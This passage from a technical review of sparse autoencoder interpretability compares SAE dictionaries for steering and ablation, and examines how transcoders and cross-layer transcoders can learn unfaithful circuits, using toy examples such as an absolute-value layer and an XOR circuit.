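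Wang and colleagues report that their measure improves steering by 52.52% over the output score. That figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Measured directly against the steering scores achieved with the output score, the average improvement is about 30%. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design.

Part of the gain over no selection may be a statistical effect. The researchers tested several subsets of latents from each SAE, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best. The highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate its true value. Choosing the subset on one set of instructions and scoring it on another would show how much of the gain remains.

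After selection, the link between interpretability and steering was weak at best, with τ = 0.08 and a confidence interval that includes zero. An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found τ = −0.07. That measure is less suitable because an SAE with a very low initial score can have a large percentage gain and still steer poorly. Both versions support the conclusion that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor predictor of how well its most effective latents steer.

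### L0 and reconstruction error as guides to steering

Assogba and colleagues found that choosing a dictionary with a higher or lower L0 or reconstruction error did not reliably improve steering. They tested 13 public Gemma Scope SAEs that had different L0 values at the same layer. They measured L0 and reconstruction error (as FVU) on their own data and compared both with the balance between safety and side effects.

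They suggest that it matters more whether a dictionary contains useful directions for the task, but they still expect very poor reconstruction or heavily mixed latents to hurt.

Their method may also be unusually tolerant of errors in single latents. It often changes tens or hundreds of latents at once, and together these changes amount to one vector. When enough latents contribute, two dictionaries can divide up the activations differently and still produce similar vectors. Steering with a single latent doesn't have this tolerance, so the result may not apply to it.

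Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9b-it successfully with SAEs that had an L0 of only about 10, and SAEs with a higher L0 performed about as well. They present this as contrary to Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability matters most at low L0, but both results can be true because Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of whole dictionaries, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected individual latents within a dictionary.

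Their success at such a low L0 is more surprising given *Sparse but Wrong*, which predicts that nearly every latent mixes several features when L0 is too low. A mixed latent can still get a good steering score if the intended concept appears in the response. The judge doesn't look for unintended concepts, so these lower the score only if they make the response less relevant or less fluent. A high steering score therefore doesn't establish that a latent's direction represents only one feature. To test that, a researcher would also have to ask the judge about features that often occur with the intended one.

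### Penalizing the SAE's weights

The regularization in the earlier sections acts on latent strengths or on the number of active latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

They applied it to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. They fixed every decoder direction at length 1, so the decoder's part of the penalty was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder.

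The penalty made most latents useless. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. Shrinking a latent's encoder weights usually lowers its encoder value, so the latent is less likely to be among the k strongest. A latent that is never active doesn't help reconstruction, so the penalty can shrink its encoder weights to zero. Under a strict test, about 35% of the surviving latents recurred in SAEs trained from other random seeds, compared with fewer than 2% of latents in SAEs trained without the penalty.

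Jedryszek and Crook steered with 300 randomly chosen surviving latents from each dictionary, testing each latent on three prompts. They always added five units along the decoder direction, so the edits had equal length and differences in recorded strength could not affect the comparison. A language model judged whether each steered response was more closely related to the latent's description than the unsteered response was.

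| | No penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latents sampled | 300 | 300 |
| Latents with a valid description | 300 | 185 |
| Steered responses scored | 900 | 555 |
| Successes | 57 | 72 |
| Success rate among scored responses | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Success rate if missing descriptions count as failures | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The success rate roughly doubled among latents with valid descriptions. But 115 of the 300 penalized latents had no valid description, so the researchers could not test them. Counting those as failures reduces the rate to 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. The difference between 57 and 72 successes in 900 attempts could easily be chance (p is about 0.2 by the paper's test). The 8.0% figure may be too low, since a latent without a description might still have a consistent effect. But it is the relevant figure for someone who picks a latent at random and needs to know what it does before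 steering with it.

Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement mainly to the loss of about 90% of the latents. They propose that removing weak or redundant directions reduces interference during steering. However, their edit adds only one decoder direction to the activation, so the other latents can't interfere at that point. Pruning could still help by removing poor latents from the pool before sampling, or by changing the surviving latents' directions during training.

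The directions of the surviving latents were hardly closer to perpendicular than those in the unpenalized SAE. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.042 with the penalty and 0.043 without it. Jedryszek and Crook did not train the obvious control, an unpenalized SAE with about 1,700 latents, but they suspect that it would learn largely similar latents.

A dictionary with a higher success rate may still contain fewer concepts to steer. If 185 out of 300 is typical, the penalized SAE has about 1,050 latents with valid descriptions, compared with about 16,000 in the other SAE. Even at half the success rate, the larger dictionary probably contains more latents that work, although many may be near-duplicates. The penalty makes a randomly chosen latent more likely to work, but a researcher who can test many latents may do better with the larger dictionary.

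### Do SAEs steer worse than simple methods?

In the 2025 paper that introduced AxBench, Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than any method that edits activations. SAEs also did worse than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights.

The SAE results depended on several choices besides the dictionary. Wu and colleagues used latents with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia and applied the same strength to every latent. A low score could therefore reflect bad directions, a wrong description or an unsuitable strength. Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs steer well when the right latents are chosen. Wang and colleagues' results support this in part, since using the output score raised average scores by 70 to 80%. Assogba and colleagues add that earlier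 studies often changed only a few latents and relied too much on automatic descriptions.

Jørgensen and Hansen published a more direct reply in May 2026. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each latent and tag, they checked whether the latent was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They excluded tags with too few posts, removed latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

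They also chose the strength separately for each latent. They clamped the latent to 20 values, from 100 to 575, and generated responses to 20 instructions at each value. To avoid choosing and testing on the same responses, they repeatedly selected the best value using some of the instructions and measured its score on the rest.

With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but below prompting. Removing the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly, whereas the filter had a large effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The effect may have been smaller here because matching latents to tags had already removed many ineffective latents.

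The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, with its original concepts. Their own tags were often simpler, such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher with these tags than with the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. The comparison with prompting is more informative because they ran both methods on the same tags. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed in the ratings for the concept alone, so simpler tags don't explain the whole improvement. Prompting still led in the overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency.

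The judge also made mistakes. Steering with a "Spain" latent once produced code with a comment and a greeting in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with students and found no clear sign that the judge favors one steering method over another, though they note that the sample was small.

The reply shows that AxBench's low SAE scores partly reflected how AxBench chose and labeled latents. It leaves open how much the individually chosen strengths contributed, because the published ablations varied L0 and the output-score filter but not the rule for setting the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well when they used the method with public SAEs. On Gemma, rerunning both LoRA with the new tags and SAE steering with one shared strength would show how much of the original gap came from the dictionary itself.

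## Ablation: how the dictionary changes what removal shows

In zero-ablation, the researcher subtracts the latent's recorded strength times its decoder direction wherever the latent is active, and keeps the error term. The recorded strength sets the size of the edit, so the researcher doesn't choose it. The researcher then measures how much the output changes, for example by the KL divergence or by the drop in one token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability). Removing other latents of similar strength shows how much of that change any edit of the same size would cause.

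The dictionary determines which tokens an ablation changes, how much it subtracts and what remains in the other latents, so ablating the same feature with two dictionaries can give different results.

### Which tokens the ablation reaches

Suppose a feature has strengths 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 on five tokens, and removing one unit of it lowers the output by 0.1. Two dictionaries each have a latent with exactly the right direction, but the latents have different thresholds.

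| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens edited | 5 | 2 |
| Total drop in output | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average drop per edited token | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Ablation with the higher-threshold dictionary removes less of the feature but has a larger average effect, because the average includes only tokens where the feature is strong.

Researchers often measure a latent only at the token where it is most active, and this token also depends on the dictionary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, changing one setting at a time so that each latent kept roughly the same meaning. On average across pairs of these SAEs, only 13.9% of latents were most active at the same token in both. Among public Gemma Scope dictionaries, with latents matched by direction, the figure was 30 to 48%.

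This accounts for much of the apparent difference between dictionaries. When Noël measured latents at each of the six SAEs' own tokens, 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects came from latents behaving differently in different SAEs. When he measured the same latents at shared tokens, this share fell to about zero. On Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the shared tokens. Using more text doesn't solve the problem, since it adds more tokens on which the dictionaries differ.

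Even two latents with identical directions can remove different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed, using models that process images. The relative difference between what two matched latents remove is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c and r are both 1 but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4. Li counts an ablation as reproduced if the same kind of error, measured on the model's output, is at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed.

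### What remains after the ablation

If a feature has strength 6 and one latent represents all of it, ablating that latent removes all 6 units. If two latents with nearly the same direction carry 3 units each, ablating one leaves half the feature. If the model needs only 2 units to produce its answer, ablating either one alone won't change the answer, but ablating both will. Absorption can hide a general feature in a similar way, because the feature's main latent stays inactive while a more specific latent carries it.

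It is hard to tell how often near-duplicate latents hide the effect of ablating just one of them. If they were the main influence on ablation effects, latents with a close neighbor should have smaller effects. Noël found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (0.22) in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Dictionaries may tend to split the features that matter most, which would mask the drop in effect that splitting causes. Ablating similar latents together would test more directly whether near-duplicates hide effects.

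Later parts of the model can also offset a removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false, using neurons and other directions in the weights rather than SAE latents. Of 81 later units that the main true-or-false signal could reach, 52 pushed against it roughly in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. If a component adds 4 to the output and a later unit responds by subtracting 1, removing the component also removes that subtraction, so the output falls by 3 rather than 4. The drop is smaller because the later unit was already opposing the component before the removal, though it looks as if the unit repaired the damage afterwards.

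This kind of compensation is a property of the model, so subtracting the same vector with two different dictionaries will produce the same response. If the results differ because of near-duplicate latents, the difference disappears when the whole feature is removed with both dictionaries.

### Controls of matched strength

An ablation's effect is hard to interpret without knowing what another edit of the same size would do. In one comparison by Noël, ablating a trained dictionary's rarest latents changed the output 0.68 times as much as ablating similarly rare latents in a random dictionary. But when each effect was divided by the length of the removed vector, the trained dictionary's effect was 1.69 times as large as the random dictionary's.

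A good control therefore matches the size of the vector that the ablation subtracts at each token. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) keeps the positions and sizes of the original edit but swaps in the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same dictionary. These directions are a fairer comparison than uniformly random ones, for the same reason as in Gurnee's test. For a group of latents, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen latents to a control group until their combined contribution is nearly as long as the original group's.

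Edits can be matched in strength by measures other than length, and the choice of measure can change the result. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary and the group of latents fixed but computed the latents' strengths in two ways, with the encoder and with a least-squares fit. They used each set of strengths to push a model from "is" to "are" or the reverse. When the two edits were matched by total length, the least-squares edit failed to switch the answer in 11 of the 175 cases where the encoder's edit succeeded, and succeeded in one case where the encoder's edit failed. When they were matched by KL divergence, the two edits agreed on all 304 inputs. But on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

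Matching edits by KL divergence also requires running each edit and looking at the output before setting its size. We can therefore use it to test whether two equally disruptive edits affect different tokens, but not which edit is more disruptive.

### Latents tied to a single token

The largest comparison of ablations across dictionaries is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied latents that respond mainly to one word, such as "triangle", and its variants. These latents make the comparison easier, because the researcher knows which output token to watch and can look for the same token's latent in another dictionary.

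The screening covered 3.9 million latents from six models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The dictionaries came from three families: Gemma Scope together with an older set for GPT-2, Llama Scope, and BatchTopK dictionaries from the research community. A screen based on activations found single-token latents 46 times as often in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost none.

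The activation rule probably contributes to that gap. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold. Cho and colleagues say this changes the activation pattern that their screen relies on. For the ablations, they instead selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's, and found 2,872 single-token latents in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries. In Gemma-2-2B, Noël found single-token latents at less than half the reported frequency, but regards this as a problem with the detection method rather than with the ablation results.

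Cho and colleagues then zero-ablated the selected latents and reported three measures:

- Necessity is the average drop in the logit of the latent's own token, over all positions where the latent is active. A layer counts as significant if its single-token latents cause larger drops than the controls do.
- Anchoring measures whether the damage reaches later layers. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it already favors. A layer counts as anchoring if ablations there significantly change the token's readout in at least one later layer.
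- Recovery is the share of latents whose token stays within twice its original rank in the logit lens at the edited layer. A token that falls from rank 10 to rank 18 counts as recovered, and one that falls to rank 50 doesn't.

Necessity was significant in 178 of 208 layers, counting each layer of each dictionary set separately. The table shows results for the dictionary sets that cover nearly all of a model's layers.

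| Model and dictionaries | Layers with significant necessity | Anchoring layers | Recovery | Median logit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% | 0.003 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% | 0.027 |
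| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% | 0.003 |

A significant drop can be small. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.002 lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%, while a drop of 0.374 lowers them by 31%. In many layers, the average drop is higher than the median because a minority of latents have large effects. "Necessity" here means that removing the latent reliably lowers the token's logit, so the model may still predict the token without it.

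The controls are also a weaker comparison than they may seem. Each one's average strength when active is within a factor of two of the single-token latent's, but the researchers measured the effect of removing it at the single-token latent's positions. Removing a control that is inactive there changes nothing, which may be why the controls' median effects were close to zero.

Controls that point toward the token's embedding have larger effects. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting single-token latents lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, and subtracting the other latents best aligned with the embedding lowered it by 1.32. Much of the effect in that layer may therefore come from subtracting any vector that resembles the token's embedding. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the drops were 0.48 and 0.04, so alignment explains much less of the effect there.

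### Does the dictionary family determine the result?

Cho and colleagues describe Gemma Scope and BatchTopK latents as causally anchored and Llama Scope latents as locally redundant, meaning that other latents make up for the one removed. Recovery is indirect evidence for redundancy. The logit lens reads the activation after the edit but before any later layer has run, so later layers cannot have compensated. Recovery therefore measures how much of the token's readout survived the subtraction. The surviving readout could come from other latents, but also from the decoder offset or the error term, which the ablation keeps.

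High recovery can also accompany a large effect on the output. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery in the table and by far the largest median logit drop. DeepSeek-R1-8B, with dictionaries from the same family, has almost as high a recovery, but its median drop is about a hundred times smaller.

Comparing Gemma Scope with Llama Scope also can't separate the effects of the dictionaries from those of the models, because no model in the study has both. Within Gemma Scope, recovery ranges from 62% to 91% depending on the model. Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence, and Cho and colleagues made two such comparisons, matching latents by token.

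| Comparison | Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope, 627 tokens | Anchoring: change in later readouts | 15,537 and 8,554 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Same tokens | Necessity: average fall in rank | 278 and 196 | 0.004 |
| Same tokens | Recovery | 67.5% and 65.6% | 0.41 |
| TopK and JumpReLU, 142 tokens | Necessity: average fall in rank | 200 and 311 | 0.036 |

The 627 matches, from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, show that the choice of dictionary can change an ablation result even when the model and token are the same. For example, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. But recovery did not differ significantly between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK. It was 96 to 98% for Llama Scope and lower for every Gemma Scope set.

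The 142 matches are between dictionaries of the same size with different activation rules, at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Here the JumpReLU latents had the larger effect. But BatchTopK had beaten Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, so Cho and colleagues argue that the activation rule can't explain the difference between families and that the rest of the training recipe is the likely cause.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The headline result for the 627 tokens is about anchoring, while the result for the 142 tokens is about necessity, where BatchTopK's advantage over Gemma Scope is small. The comparisons also differ: BatchTopK isn't the same rule as TopK, one comparison covers many layers and the other only layer 1, and the BatchTopK dictionaries have twice as many latents as the Gemma Scope ones.

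Whether TopK or JumpReLU shows the larger effect depends on how the researchers measure necessity. Their analysis of sparsity in layer 1 reports logits rather than ranks and does not match the tokens. In that analysis, the average logit drop was 0.152 for a TopK dictionary with 25 active latents and 0.039 for a JumpReLU dictionary with 26. Ranks and logits can disagree because a small drop in logit may move a token below hundreds of others with similar scores, while a larger drop may leave a token with a large lead still in first place.

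In the same analysis, the effect of ablation also seemed to depend on the number of active latents (L0). As k rose from 25 to 100 in the TopK dictionaries, the average logit drop shrank from 0.152 to 0.036. Noël likewise found the largest ablation effects in an SAE with half as many active latents as the others, and attributes this to each latent carrying more of the reconstruction. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend between 14 and 95 active latents, so the explanation doesn't apply everywhere. Still, anyone comparing one dictionary from each family at a single sparsity level could easily mistake an effect of L0 for an effect of the family.

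### Do decoder lengths explain the difference?

An appendix compares two JumpReLU dictionaries trained differently, again in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. The median damage on a log₂ scale was 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the community dictionary. If the scale measures the change in the token's rank, these medians correspond to 1.4-fold and 4.2-fold falls. Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's ablations do less damage because its decoder directions are constrained to length 1, while the community dictionary's are not.

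The length of a decoder direction can't have this effect by itself, because a longer direction with a proportionally lower strength contributes the same vector. Li uses this fact to check the ablation procedure on rescaled copies of each SAE.

The length of the decoder directions also can't explain the contrast between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, because every direction in both has length 1 by the time anyone ablates a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) kept its directions at length 1 throughout training, and He and colleagues rescaled theirs to length 1 afterwards.

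A length constraint could still change which dictionary the SAE learns. For example, a TopK SAE that ranks latents only by encoder value may drop a latent with a low value and a long direction, even if it contributes a lot. He et al. avoid this by multiplying each encoder value by the direction's length before choosing the top k. The two JumpReLU recipes probably differ in more than the length constraint, so isolating its effect would require training two dictionaries with recipes that differ only in that constraint, then comparing the sizes of the vectors that ablation removes.

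### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

Zero-ablation assumes that zero is a sensible replacement for a component's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no particular reason to expect this for neurons and attention heads. Zero is a more natural choice for most SAE latents, which are inactive on most tokens. But removing one latent while keeping the others that are usually active with it can still produce a combination that the model never encounters.

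Mean-ablation instead treats the latent's average over some reference texts as neutral. It removes the latent's variation around that average but keeps the average. The formula from Guo and colleagues implies that it also adds the average at tokens where the latent is inactive.

Mean-ablation and zero-ablation are nearly the same for rare latents. The example latents that Cho and colleagues list for GPT-2 are active on roughly 0.01 to 0.02% of tokens. A latent that activates with strength 5 on 0.02% of tokens has an average activation of 0.001, so when it is active, mean-ablation removes 4.999 units and zero-ablation removes 5.

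For latents that are active on almost every token, the difference can be large and can depend on the dictionary. Suppose the activations on three tokens contain 9, 10 and 11 units along a direction. One dictionary assigns these full amounts to a latent, and another puts the constant 9 units in its decoder offset.

| | No offset | Offset of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent's strengths | 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2 |
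| Units removed by zero-ablation | 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Change from mean-ablation | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 |

Zero-ablation makes the latent look far more important in the first dictionary, while mean-ablation makes the same edit in both. But if the model needs the constant part, mean-ablation won't show it.

Zero-ablation can also do more than erase a distinction. Ahmad and colleagues place each ablation on a scale where 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. If a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, setting it to 2 on a true statement removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 gives −2 on this scale. This pushes the model well past "false", so the change in output overstates the effect of losing the signal. Mean-ablation gives a value near 0 on the scale on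 average if the reference texts are balanced, but not for every pair of statements.

Resampling replaces the latent's strength with one from another input, which keeps each value realistic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two versions. One draws a new strength at every token, and the other only where the latent is already active. The second tests whether the exact strength matters, but can't show what would happen if the latent were absent. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant replacement that harms the model's predictions least, so that the remaining damage reflects the lost information more than a badly chosen value.

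## Tracing a circuit: when sparsity rewards a different computation

Ablating a latent can show that the model's output depends on it, but not how the model computed it or what it affects next. Researchers answer those questions by tracing circuits, usually with transcoders. SAEs are less suitable because an MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next, and its nonlinearity makes the effect of one latent on another depend on the rest of the input. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP.

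This creates a risk that SAEs don't have. An SAE describes what an activation contains, but a researcher who reads a circuit from a transcoder also claims to know how the MLP computed its output. The training loss doesn't test that claim. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues use, the loss is the squared error in the predicted MLP output plus an L1 penalty on feature activations. If two transcoders reproduce the MLP's outputs equally well by different steps, the penalty favors the one with the smaller total feature activation, even if the other's steps are closer to the MLP's own.

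Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the model. An unfaithful one can match the model on all of its training data but respond differently to new inputs. The transcoder has to match the model's activations at every layer, which limits how far the two can diverge, but Olah shows that they can diverge even within one layer.

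### From replacement model to attribution graph

The simplest approach uses a separate transcoder for each layer, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction of the third MLP's output is therefore

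ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ list the latent strengths in the first three layers, and D₁₃ holds the directions that first-layer latents write to the third layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trace a circuit in five steps:

1. They build a replacement model by swapping every MLP output for its reconstruction. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.
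2. For a single prompt, they adjust the replacement model until it reproduces the original run exactly. They add the error terms back and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values.
3. They draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value aₛ × w, where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the total weight of all direct routes from s to t.
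4. They prune the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behavior.
5. They intervene on latents in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold is applied. For example, a latent might receive 1.5 from one source (strength 3, weight 0.5), −0.4 from another (strength 2, weight −0.2) and 0.3 from an error term. Its value is then 1.4, and it is active if its threshold is below 1.4.

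The second step makes the outputs match on the chosen prompt even if the latents use the wrong mechanism, so only the interventions in the last step can reveal a difference.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organizations, gives a typical graph of Gemma-2-2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One path runs from Dallas to "Texas" latents and then to latents that promote "Austin". Other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. Such a shortcut may exist in the model, but training a transcoder for sparsity can also create one.

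### A latent that memorizes one input

Olah's toy model is a single layer that replaces each entry of its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the layer's own neurons almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input, p, so that it made up 5% of the data. This input has a 1 in each of its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The layer does not treat p specially, but the transcoder learned a latent for it that contributes

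p × ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

to the output, where s and b are learned numbers. If s = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU gives 1 on p, since p · p = 3, and the latent outputs p. When only one of the three entries is nonzero, p · x is at most 1 and the latent is silent. The latents for the three separate entries also changed, so that they no longer activated on p.

Both solutions give the right output on p, but the memorizing latent is cheaper:

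| On input p | Separate latents | Memorizing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output, first three entries | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Active latents | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths, with decoder directions of length 1 | 3 | 1.73 |

If the model itself has not memorized the input, such a latent can form only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparse activations. Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity pressure and found that the amount of memorization depended on their product, so stronger sparsity pressure can make up for less repetition.

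To detect memorization, Olah measures the length along p of a latent's contribution on p, then subtracts the latent's largest contribution to any one of the three entries. Negative results count as zero. The memorizing latent scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A latent for the first entry alone scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative.

The two mechanisms can give different outputs when the input changes. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.8, the layer outputs 0.8, 1 and 1. The memorizing latent's value also falls to 0.8, so it outputs 0.8 for all three entries, unless other latents become active and correct it. An attribution graph for p would show the second and third inputs contributing to the first output, although in the real layer they have no effect on it.

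A memorizing latent is correct when the model has memorized the text, as language models sometimes do. But a frequently repeated text can produce this kind of latent whether or not the model has memorized it.

### Matching the layer's derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three nonzero entries of p, the layer's Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing latent in the example has 1 in all nine places. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two tables:

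‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating the full tables for a large model would take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplies both tables by the same random vector v and penalizes ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖². On average, this equals the full penalty up to a constant factor.

In the toy model, this removed the memorizing latent, though the latents for the three repeated entries remained slightly distorted. The transcoder can also get around the penalty. For example, a latent with value ReLU(10x − 9.9) equals only 0.1 at x = 1 but has a derivative of 10, so it can change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to an L1 penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the benefit of using such latents.

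Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the feature and nine small ones for everything else those neurons represent. Matching the small components would copy side effects of superposition. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary and advises low confidence in its claims. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has since compared Jacobians in transcoders for real models.

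Transcoders can still be better than SAEs for studying an MLP, despite the risk that they show a wrong mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model whose MLP writes known vectors. The transcoder's decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error, even though the SAE receives its target as input.

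### Skipping a step between layers

PLTs can misdescribe what happens inside a layer, but a CLT can also leave out a step between layers, because its latents write to layers far beyond the one they read. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) predicted that cross-layer latents would simplify circuits, but warned that the resulting causal description probably differs from what the model does.

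In graphs by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from an input token to the output had a length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of "Copenhagen" latents, which the CLT merged into latents in layer 1. But the PLT graph also showed "Copenhagen" latents activating a "Denmark" latent, after which the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other. The CLT graph didn't show this interaction. If it happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt.

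Merging is appropriate when several layers build up the same feature in parallel. It is wrong when a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model of the second kind, with weights set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

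e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
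| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no second-layer latents, only eight first-layer latents that worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and corrected the intermediate values.

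A single latent can recognize a combination. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 on the first row of the table and 0 on the other 15 inputs. The sum of four such latents, one for each true combination, gives i without using e, f, g or h.

An intervention distinguishes the two mechanisms. On the first row, e and g are both 1. Deleting e before the second layer runs leaves a sum of 1, so i falls from 1 to 0. The CLT's circuit has no path from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

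### Why the penalty favors the shortcut

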